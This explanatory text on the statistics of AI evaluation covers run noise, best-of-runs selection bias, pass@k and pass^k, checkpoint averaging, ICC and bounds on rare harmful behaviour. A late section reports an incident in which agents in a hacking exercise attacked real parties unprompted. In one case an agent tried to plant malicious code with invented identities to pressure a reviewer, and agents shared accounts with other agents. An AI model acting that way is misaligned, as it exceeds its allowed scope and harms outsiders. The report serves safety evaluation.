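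Averaging over many runs also makes tiny differences statistically significant. If A answers each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly 60% of the time and B 61% of the time, the difference between their scores on a single run each has a standard error of 7 points, but averaging enough runs will almost certainly detect the one-point gap. The evaluator has to decide separately whether one point matters.

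### The best of several runs

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator reports whatever the planned runs show. If a developer runs a benchmark ten times and publishes the highest score, that score will be too high. For normally distributed scores, the best of ten equal runs lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

| Number of equal runs | Expected best score above the mean | With a standard deviation of 1.5 points |
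|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 |

If one developer publishes the best of ten runs and another publishes a single run of an equally good system, the first will report the higher score ten times out of eleven, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to have the highest score.

Developers more often choose between variants of a model than between runs of the same one, and in that case the winner may really be better. Suppose ten variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the run noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On average, the winner's measured score will be about 2.8 points above that of the average variant, of which 0.9 points are real and 1.9 are luck. Releasing this variant makes sense, but the developer should rerun the benchmark and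 publish the new score, which didn't influence the choice.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that rates models based on users' votes for the better of two anonymous answers. The site allowed some companies to test several variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. The paper counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the release of Llama 4.

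Researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models to see how much ratings could differ by chance. The copies were rated 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a 95% interval of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11, so a 17-point gap between identical models is unremarkable. With that much noise, the highest-rated of 27 identical variants would be expected to score a little over 20 points above its true rating.

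They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. That gap is slightly more than two standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much selection could raise the best rating in its simulation. In a summary box, testing 10 variants raises it by about 100 points, while in the main text, testing 20 raises it by about 50. The first figure would require the variants' ratings to have a standard deviation of 65 points and the second only 27, so the second is easier to reconcile with the experiments. Neither figure shows how much any real company gained, because the ratings of the private variants are not public. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

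Singh and colleagues propose that the site publish every score and limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. Three equally good variants would still give an advantage of 0.85 standard deviations, but readers could allow for it if all the scores were public.

### Reasoning gains that shrank

In early 2025, many research groups used reinforcement learning to improve small reasoning models and reported large gains on competition mathematics. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested these models on the same software and hardware, using the best settings they could find for each model. They ran each model ten times on the small competitions and three times on the larger benchmarks.

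The table shows how far six models were ahead of R1-Distill 1.5B, the model they all started from. It scored 28.7% on AIME'24 and 22.3% on AIME'25. The standard errors follow from the published standard deviations and cover run noise only:

| Model | Lead on AIME'24 | Standard error | Lead on AIME'25 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 0.2 points | 2.4 | −1.0 points | 2.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
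| Open-RS3 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 | 2.6 | 8.0 | 2.1 |

The 10–15% gains reported for Open-RS disappeared. DeepScaleR's gains held up on both competitions. The paper also says that STILL-3 showed no significant improvement. That seems too harsh for AIME'24, where STILL-3 leads the original model by 2.6 standard errors, but it did little better than that model on the next year's problems.

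Too few runs can't fully explain the lost gains. According to the paper's overview, Open-RS's developers had averaged 32 attempts per problem, which would reduce the standard error from run noise to about 1 point. Differences in prompts, settings or hardware are more likely to explain a gain that large. One Open-RS model's score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters.

The paper probably overstates the noise between runs too. It reports a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but scores on 30 independent problems can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Most of the standard deviations in its AIME results are between 3 and 7 points. The 15-point figure may be the difference between the best and worst runs.

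Other gains were real on the tested problems but didn't carry over to new ones. LIMR, a model trained from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, scored 10 points higher than the original on AIME'24, a gain of more than six standard errors, but 0.9 points lower on AIME'25. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this pattern to overfitting, meaning the training suited the familiar problems too closely. More runs of AIME'24 would not have revealed it. The explanation is probably incomplete, since LIMR also gained 12 points on MATH500.

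Later work confirms that scores on small mathematics competitions remain noisy even after some averaging. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found high variance on AIME 2025 for every model it tested and warns that two sets of five runs can give different results. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) evaluated the same models three times, with eight attempts per problem each time. Qwen3-1.7B scored 21.7%, 20.4% and 27.1% on one competition, but its average over four competitions stayed between 34.0% and 35.3% because some of the noise cancelled out.

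### A better checkpoint or a better training method

A paired test can show that one trained model is better than another without showing that its training method is better, because the random seed used in training also affects the result. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. More of these pairs differed significantly than chance would explain on one question-answering benchmark, but fewer did on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

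The two models may really differ, so these results aren't false alarms in the usual sense. But a researcher who trained one model with each method could easily attribute a difference to the method when it came from the seed.

Variation between training runs can be larger than the improvements researchers are looking for. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which describes fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek, scores varied more between three training seeds than they did with any change to the data or training recipe. The paper estimates that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs per method, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. By the formula from the planning section, both numbers imply a standard deviation of about 5 points between training runs. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of this variation,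 but evaluating a single checkpoint repeatedly would not reveal it.

### Averaging a model's last checkpoints

Training a large model many times is usually too expensive, but developers already save checkpoints during training, and the scores of neighbouring checkpoints vary. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that the scores of the last 30 checkpoints of a model with 1 billion parameters spanned 1.7 points on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. If this variation were all noise, picking the best of the 30 would give a score almost 0.9 points too high, a bias that averaging them avoids.

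The researchers tested whether averaging helps developers choose training data. Developers often train a small model on each candidate dataset and use the best dataset for the large model, hoping that the ranking stays the same. The researchers trained a model of 60 million parameters and one of about 1 billion on each of 25 datasets. For each of the 300 possible pairs, they checked whether the small and large models agreed on which dataset was better.

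They then replaced each final checkpoint's score with the average score of the last five checkpoints. (They averaged the scores and did not merge the models.) To score the models, they measured how much probability each one gave to the text of the correct answers, which is less noisy than counting right answers. For the average over 30 tasks, the share of correctly ranked pairs changed as follows:

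| Scores averaged | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| None, final checkpoints only | 68.9% |
| Small models | 70.7% |
| Large models | 69.5% |
| Both | 71.3% |

The total rise of 2.4 percentage points corresponds to about seven more pairs out of 300. The paper gives no confidence interval for this rise, and the pairs are not independent because each dataset appears in 24 of them.

In the paper's full table, averaging both sets of scores improved the ranking on 12 individual tasks, made it worse on 6 and left it unchanged on 12. The table therefore doesn't support the statement in the paper's text that averaging improved the ranking on all but two tasks. The ranking got worse on ARC Easy, MMLU Pro, SocialIQA, PIQA, CommonsenseQA and BBH, each by less than 1 point. The largest improvement on a single task was only 1.6 points, on HellaSwag. The unchanged tasks include all the mathematics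 and programming tasks, perhaps because intermediate scores were not available for them.

The results with ordinary accuracy scores are harder to interpret. The share of pairs that the 30-task average ranked correctly rose from 62% to 77%, but the share fell from 62% to 50% for the average of one group of tasks, in which models write out their answers. Few individual tasks changed by more than 1 or 2 points. The large changes in opposite directions for the two averages suggest that these combined scores are fragile, so they are weak evidence for or against averaging.

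Heineman and colleagues also used the small models to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. Averaging the small models' checkpoints reduced the prediction error on 19 of the 30 tasks in the full table (20 according to the paper's text) and increased it on 10. Overall, averaging seems to help modestly and takes little extra work if the checkpoint scores already exist.

Wang reports a clearer gain from combining checkpoint averaging with paired comparison. He used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs of a coding model that started from the same checkpoint. With one attempt per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, which is not statistically significant. When he averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the difference was 3.5 standard errors. A difference that large would occur by chance in about one in 2,000 comparisons of equally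 good systems.

This improvement is about what one would expect. In these training runs, the standard error from run noise was about six times that from task noise, so averaging five results should roughly double $z$. However, the result comes from a single pair of training runs, so it doesn't show that the better method would do better again with new seeds.

### Why the average lags behind an improving model

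Averaging checkpoints assumes that the model has more or less stopped improving. If its true score is still rising by $g$ points per checkpoint, the average of the last $k$ checkpoints describes the model as it was in the middle of that period, so it is too low by

$$\text{lag} = \frac{g\,(k-1)}{2}$$

Suppose the score rises by 0.5 points per checkpoint and each measurement has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The typical total error combines the remaining noise with the lag:

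| Checkpoints averaged | Standard error from noise | Lag | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 0 points | 1.5 points |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Three checkpoints give the best estimate here, and averaging nine is worse than using the last one alone.

In a comparison of two models, the lag from averaging cancels if both are improving at the same rate. Otherwise it favours the model that is improving more slowly. For example, if model A has just reached 40.5% after gaining half a point per checkpoint, and model B has levelled off at 40%, A is now ahead. But the averages over the last five checkpoints are 39.5% for A and 40% for B, so B would wrongly rank first.

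A model that improves steadily during training can appear noisy, because its score changes from one checkpoint to the next. When Heineman and colleagues measured noise over a whole training run, they corrected for this by subtracting the average improvement per checkpoint from the average change between consecutive checkpoints.

An evaluator can avoid most of the lag by fitting a straight line through the recent scores and using its value at the last checkpoint. With five checkpoints in the example above, this removes the 1-point lag but increases the standard error from 0.7 to 1.2 points, so the total error is about the same as for the plain average. The line is better when two models are improving at different rates, because its error doesn't favour either of them. Running the final checkpoint several times avoids all of the lag but takes more compute.

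## Choosing between the average, the best and the worst of several runs

Two agents with the same average score can suit different kinds of work. Suppose a steady agent solves the same 300 of 500 tasks every time and never solves the rest, while an erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving any task on any attempt. They differ once each has attempted every task five times:

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
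|---|---|---|
| pass@1, the average chance that one attempt succeeds | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5, the chance that all five attempts succeed | 60% | 8% |

(The erratic agent's figures are $1 - 0.4^5$ and $0.6^5$.)

A programmer whose tests catch every wrong solution can retry until one passes, and would do better with the erratic agent. A hotel that lets an agent change bookings unsupervised would do better with the steady one, provided it knows which requests the agent can handle. A company whose clerks check every result and fix errors by hand would do about equally well with either, because both make the same number of errors on average. Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities also need pass@k, since an attacker can try again.

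Counting the best result on each task can give a much higher score than the best single run of the benchmark. In the KTH experiment, DeepSWE-preview's ten scores in the R2E-Gym harness ranged from 31.6% to 37.0%, but its pass@5, the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts, was 52.9%, because different runs solved different tasks.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an evaluator has run each of $N$ tasks $m$ times, with $s_i$ successes and $f_i$ failures on task $i$. Bjarnason and colleagues use these estimators, which work for any $k$ up to $m$:

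$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{\binom{s_i}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{\binom{f_i}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

The binomial coefficient $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $m$ runs. If a system succeeds in 6 of 10 runs of a task, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 6 of them contain only successes, so the task contributes 2.4% to pass^5. It contributes 100% to pass@5, because with only four failures, any five runs must include a success.

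Raising the observed success rate to the power $k$ is a simple shortcut, but it gives biased results. If a task has a 50% success rate, the true chance of succeeding in both of two runs is 25%. The shortcut gives 100% if both runs succeed, 25% if one does and 0% if neither does, which averages 37.5%. The estimator above gives 100% only when both succeed and 0% otherwise, so it averages the correct 25%. For pass@2, the equivalent shortcut gives too low a result, averaging 62.5% instead of 75%.

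A pass@k or pass^k score means little without its $k$, since pass@k can only rise as $k$ grows and pass^k can only fall. A sensible $k$ for pass^k is the number of times in a row the task needs to be done correctly. For example, an agent that writes a weekly report correctly 99% of the time has a 59% chance of going a year without a mistake. Twenty successes in twenty runs would not establish a 99% success rate, because an agent with a 97% rate would produce them more than half the time.

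### Measured gaps

The KTH results lie between the two imaginary agents. The table compares them with two predictions based on pass@1 alone. One treats every task as equally hard, and the other uses the Beta distribution from the 500-task example:

| | DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | Devstral-2, nano-agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| pass^5, measured | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| pass^5 if all tasks were equally hard | 0.5% | 10.3% |
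| pass^5 from the Beta distribution | 13.1% | 38.4% |
| pass@5, measured | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| pass@5 if all tasks were equally hard | 87.9% | 99.4% |
| pass@5 from the Beta distribution | 59.1% | 85.6% |

Raising a published score to the fifth power badly underestimates how often these agents succeed five times in a row. The Beta distribution gives a closer estimate, though DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 were both more consistent than it predicts.

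In their summary, Bjarnason and colleagues describe 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but it is the largest gap between pass@1 and pass@5. The gap between the worst case (pass^5) and the best case (pass@5) is 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview alone, according to their table. The 24.9-point gap is for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, which scored 35.4% with one attempt and 60.3% with five. Even with five attempts, it scored lower there than it did with one attempt in nano-agent.

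The pass^k metric comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, cite its best-known result: GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of retail tasks in one attempt, but only on 25% in all eight. (They print the second figure as pass@8, though their explanation describes pass^8.)

Microsoft's Thinkingbox has a larger set of repeated runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 business workflows, such as refunding part of an order or giving an employee access to an application, with 20 runs of each. A simulated user makes the request and reveals some facts only if the agent asks. The system then checks the final state of the database, so an agent fails if it changes the wrong record or makes an extra change, even if its reply sounds good.

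Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass@1, at 66.5%, and completed 47.5% of the workflows in all 20 runs (pass^20). Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, had a pass@1 of 57.4% and a pass^20 of 17.6%. GPT-5.4's pass@1 was 65.4%, within the margin of error of Claude Opus 5's, but its pass^20 seems to be much lower. LayerLens' *The test your agent never took*, a blog post from a company that sells evaluation tools, quotes a pass@1 of 65.36% and a pass^20 of 25.25% for the benchmark's strongest model, without naming it. The first number exactly matches GPT-5.4's score in the current paper, so the post probably draws on an earlier version in which GPT-5.4 was the strongest model. If so, GPT-5.4's pass^20 is about 22 points below Claude Opus 5's.

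The smaller Qwen3.8-27B shows the widest range. It completed 89.4% of the workflows at least once, 51.7% on an average attempt and 10.9% on every attempt.

A business couldn't get that 89.4% by retrying. Thinkingbox resets the database before each attempt, whereas a real hotel would be left with the wrong booking. Many failed attempts also ended normally after making valid changes to the database, so the business would not know which of the twenty attempts to keep. The figure is more informative for developers, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. When Li and colleagues trained the same model on the benchmark's pass-or-fail results, its pass@1 rose to 60.8%.

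### Reliability on longer tasks

A single attempt at a task with many dependent steps resembles a pass^k test, because every step must succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability $r$, all $n$ steps succeed with probability $r^n$. At 98% per step, an agent completes a 30-step workflow 55% of the time. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports that success followed this geometric pattern in 10,664 attempts and depended more on the number of steps than on the length of the text the model had to keep track of.

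Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than geometrically as tasks get longer. They ran ten open-weight models three times each on 396 tasks, sorted by how long a person would need. Average pass@1 fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more. To calculate a geometric prediction, they assume that long tasks have four times as many steps as short ones and raise a model's short-task score to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B, this predicts 33.0% on long tasks, but the model scored 22.2%.

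The same calculation suggests the opposite when applied to all ten models. Eight of them did at least as well on long tasks as it predicts, and DeepSeek V3 scored 84.8% against a prediction of 74.5%. The paper's explanation, that one error tends to lead to more, would not produce a faster decline either, because errors that cluster in some attempts leave more of the others error-free. Mittal's simpler pattern is therefore the better working assumption, although one value of $r$ probably won't hold for every kind of task.

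Human working time is a poor measure of how long a task is for an agent. Partial-credit scores for software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but for document processing they fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some documents that take a person 45 to 60 minutes take an agent four to eight tool calls.

Khanal and colleagues also propose a "variance amplification factor", which divides the variance of results on longer tasks by the variance on shorter ones, and they advise choosing models with a high value. The factor exceeded 2.3 for the four strongest models and was below 1.3 for the others. These differences mostly follow from the models' average success rates, because pass-or-fail results vary most at a 50% success rate. Variance therefore rises when a model's success rate falls from 94% to 83%, but shrinks when it falls from 18% to 5%. For GLM-4.5 Air, the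 two averages alone give a factor of 2.35, close to the reported 2.37. The factor measures variance across tasks, so it doesn't show whether repeated attempts at the same long task agree.

### Intraclass correlation

The gap between pass@1 and pass^2 has a simple meaning. A task with success rate $p_i$ contributes $p_i$ to pass@1 and $p_i^2$ to pass^2, and the difference is $p_i(1-p_i)$, its run variance. Averaged over tasks,

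$$\text{pass@1} - \text{pass}^{\wedge}2 = \text{run variance} = \text{pass@2} - \text{pass@1}$$

LayerLens reports two runs of Qwen3.7 Max on SWE-bench Verified, which scored 70.6% and 72.8%. The model passed 66.4% of the tasks in both runs and 77.0% in at least one. The average score is 71.7%, halfway between 66.4% and 77.0%, and the run variance is 0.053.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is task variance as a share of total variance. This share ranged from 30% to 77% on GAIA. The ICC equals the correlation between two runs' results on the same tasks, so the steady agent has an ICC of 1 and the erratic agent an ICC of 0. Mustahsan and colleagues took the measure from medicine and psychology, where researchers use it to check whether repeated measurements of the same patient agree. By the guidelines Mustahsan and colleagues adopt, an ICC of 0.75 or higher is good and an ICC below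 0.50 is poor.

The ICC can be roughly calculated from Li and colleagues' results, because the standard error across tasks shows how widely the task averages are spread. It is about 0.82 for Claude Opus 5, 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and 0.47 for Kimi-K3, in line with their pass^20 scores. GPT-6 Astra averaged only 58.3% on the benchmark, but its ICC is about 0.85, so it was more consistent than GPT-5.4 about which workflows it completed.

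The ICC is a poor guide for choosing between systems whose averages differ. Mustahsan and colleagues advise trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC also improves. On their sample of FRAMES questions, with web search, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 77.3% and an ICC of 0.50, while GPT-4o had an accuracy of 63.5% and an ICC of 0.74. GPT-5's gain is suspect by their rule, yet GPT-5 is also more likely to be right twice in a row, since the identity above gives it a pass^2 of about 68%, compared with 57% for GPT-4o. If success rates follow Beta distributions with these averages and ICCs, GPT-4o's pass^k would only match GPT-5's at about k = 20. A buyer who knows how many consecutive successes the job requires should compare pass^k at that number.

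Estimating the ICC takes fewer runs than the same paper suggests. The paper recommends at least 32 runs for complex reasoning, and its estimates fall as runs are added, from 0.706 with two runs to 0.662 with 64 for GPT-4o on the middle level of GAIA. Most of that fall occurs because the paper's formula lacks Wang's correction for run noise. With the correction, the two-run estimates are within about 0.01 of the 64-run estimates in five of the paper's six cases. The exception is GPT-4o on the hardest level, which has only 26 questions, where the corrected two-run estimate is 0.20 and the 64-run estimate is 0.30.

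### Measurement error or a property of the system?

Statisticians usually treat variation between repeated measurements as error. Miller and Wang take this approach when they average runs to compare models more precisely. Li and colleagues treat the variation as a result in its own right, because a customer gets one attempt, not the average of twenty. Mustahsan and colleagues describe variation within a task both as measurement noise and as something developers can reduce with better prompts or tools.

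Evaluators can resolve much of the disagreement by asking whether users would meet the same variation. If the model samples a different plan each time it handles a refund, customers will notice, and averaging hides a real weakness. But users would not meet variation caused by the test itself, such as when the evaluator's server drops a connection or a model grader gives the same answer different scores.

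Separating the agent's own failures from those caused by the test setup matters more for pass^k than for the average. Suppose a flawless agent loses 2% of its attempts to random crashes in the evaluator's cluster. Its pass@1 falls from 100% to 98%, but its pass^20 falls to 67%. More runs would not correct either figure. In LayerLens's two runs, 53 tasks changed result, and LayerLens says it can't tell how many changed because of timeouts or unreliable tests. In Thinkingbox, the simulated user's replies can also vary, so some of the drop from pass@1 to pass^20 may come from the simulated user rather than the agent.

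In a trial run by Khanal and colleagues, three models on free accounts reached their daily limit after the short tasks but before the long ones, which inflated their apparent pass@1 by up to 15%. The paper counts this as model unreliability, yet its main study uses paid accounts instead. Switching was the right decision for measuring the models, since the limit came with the account, but a company planning to rely on the free service should count those failures.

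### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply a similar split to a system's mistakes. They want to know whether AI systems that do something unintended will fail unpredictably or in the same way each time, as a system pursuing a wrong goal might. For each task, they divide the error into squared bias, which measures how far the system's average answer is from the correct one, and variance, which measures how much its answers scatter. They call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence".

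With squared error on a pass-or-fail task, the error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. The share is then simply $p$, the success rate. Over a whole benchmark with average success rate $\bar p$, it becomes

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \bar p\,(1-\text{ICC})$$

The steady agent scores 0 and the erratic agent 0.6. If a system's success rate rose from 30% to 90% while its ICC stayed at 0.5, its error-incoherence would triple from 0.15 to 0.45, even though it would make far fewer mistakes.

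The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that led to longer reasoning, and on coding tasks that took more actions. On the science and general knowledge questions, accuracy was lower where reasoning was longer. By the formula above, lower accuracy would tend to reduce error-incoherence, so the success rate doesn't explain the increase on those questions. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the paper calls the second trend noisy.

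Averaging reduces only the variance part of the error. When the team averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance shrank in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. They add that averaging is impractical for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

The paper drew strong criticism on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers discuss new work. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that variance's share of the error doesn't show how large the error is. A rock would count as perfectly coherent, and a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 as extremely incoherent. He sees no reason why that model could not pursue a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's co-authors, replied that having such a model would put us in a much better position. He also expects simple measurements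 to predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do.

RobertM is right about the measure. An agent that fails one attempt in a thousand at every task has an error-incoherence of 0.999, while one that always fails has an error-incoherence of 0. Reporting the variance and the squared bias separately would avoid this problem. The dispute was also partly about the word "incoherence", which the conference abstract used and the revised paper changed to "error-incoherence". *From drift to hot mess failures*, a later post on the same forum, notes that one of the paper's authors has since suggested a narrower label, roughly the consistency of errors across samples.

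*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment leaves room for other explanations because it groups questions by how long the models reasoned about them, and questions that need long reasoning are also harder. The hot mess paper partly addresses this by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence and about the same accuracy, so differences between questions can't be the whole explanation. But the models chose how long to reason, and an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave the models larger reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Claude Sonnet 4.

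## Testing for rare or harmful behaviour

A safety evaluator wants to know how often a system does something harmful, and sometimes whether it ever does. One run without the harmful behaviour is weak evidence that it never does. If an agent wrongly deletes files in 30% of its runs, an evaluator who runs it once will miss the problem 70% of the time. An evaluator who runs it ten times will miss the problem only about 3% of the time, because $0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$.

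Rarer behaviour takes far more runs to find:

| Rate of the behaviour | Chance that ten runs all miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Expected cases in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 9 | 300,000 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 29,956 | 100 |

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a system completes $n$ independent runs without misbehaving. If it misbehaves with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

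$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$. Ten clean runs leave an upper bound of 26% (the rule gives 30%), a hundred leave 3%, and 3,000 leave 0.1%. A developer with 3,000 clean runs therefore can't rule out a rate of 1,000 cases in a million uses.

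If the evaluator sees one failure, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$. It is about $6.3/n$ with two failures and $7.8/n$ with three. These are upper bounds on the true rate, not estimates of it. Even a system that never misbehaves, and so produces a clean record, would have a bound above zero.

The bound also depends on how many different prompts the runs cover. Suppose one prompt in a hundred always triggers the harmful behaviour and the others never do, so the average rate is 1%. An evaluator who runs 3,000 randomly chosen prompts once each is practically certain to see the behaviour. If the evaluator instead runs ten randomly chosen prompts 300 times each, there is a 90% chance that none of them triggers it. Both plans produce 3,000 runs, but only the first justifies a bound of 0.1% for users' prompts, and only if the test prompts resemble what users will send.

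### Three completed attacks in ten attempts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses simulated computer networks to measure whether a model can carry out a cyberattack on its own. One of these simulations, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

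The 95% interval for the completion rate runs from 11% to 60%, using the Wilson method. That estimate is imprecise, but three completions are enough to show that the model can complete the task. If the true rate is 30%, there would have been a 17% chance of no completions in a test with five attempts.

AISI concludes that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. "At least" is justified because results were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could attack a well-defended one.

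A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. This doubling is weak evidence of an improvement. If the twenty attempts, nine of them successful, were split at random into two groups of ten, the successes would be divided at least this unevenly 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). AISI would need about 40 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between completion rates of 30% and 60%.

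AISI describes the newer checkpoint's results as stronger, and a second network, "Cooling Tower", provides further evidence for this. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had failed to complete it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, a test that combines both networks gives p ≈ 0.07. An improvement is plausible, but the completion counts don't establish it.

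The success rates of other models are just as uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to complete "The Last Ones" in all ten of its attempts, which puts an upper bound of 26% on its success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also never completed it, but had only five attempts with the full token budget, so its upper bound is 45%. The average number of steps completed is more informative, because every attempt contributes to it even when none succeeds. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

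### Ten incidents in 122 runs

In late July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The institute's *Incident Report*, from August, says that in 10 of the 122 runs of a hacking exercise, agents had acted against real people and organisations on the open internet, although nobody had told them to. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person reviewing it. A human reviewer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real harm.

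If all the runs were alike and independent, 10 out of 122 would give a rate of 8.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.5% to 14.4%. But the exercise covered seven models, and nearly all the incidents came from one. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Claude Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies these counts:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
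|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The overall rate of 8.2% is too low for Claude Mythos 5 and probably too high for the other five models. A clean record is weak evidence about any one of those five, though, because they averaged about nine runs each, and nine clean runs put an upper bound of 28% on the rate.

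Even runs of the same model differed in their setup. They used two different simulated networks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. The faulty prompts only partly explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Nine runs with incidents may therefore be closer to three or four independent events, and the intervals understate the true uncertainty.

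The developers' filters against cyber misuse were also switched off, and the agents had open internet access, so the rates don't apply to the products available to the public. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The runs do show that it can happen without anyone asking for it.

### Refusals that change between repeats

Safety tests often send a model a harmful request and record whether it refuses. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open-weight models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on 876 such requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all get the same label.

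Some of these changes come from mixing temperatures. At a fixed temperature of 1, 13% to 24% of requests received different labels in five attempts, compared with 5% to 12% at temperature 0. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable category, probably because it is unclear whether they are harmful. Counting partial help as a refusal reduced the average share of requests whose labels changed from 24.9% to 11.4%.

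Larsen found that the label on a single Llama 3.1 8B answer matched the most common label among 20 answers to the same request 92.5% of the time, and recommends at least three attempts per request. But the most common label is the wrong standard for a dangerous request. A model that refuses 16 times and complies four times would count as refusing, although anyone who asks again a few times will probably get what they want. The recommended minimum of three attempts would produce only refusals 51% of the time for such a request.

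The number of unsafe prompts keeps growing as evaluators add attempts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used the 313 harmful requests of the StrongREJECT benchmark without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. They compared one answer at temperature 0 with 10,000 answers at temperature 1:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
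|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
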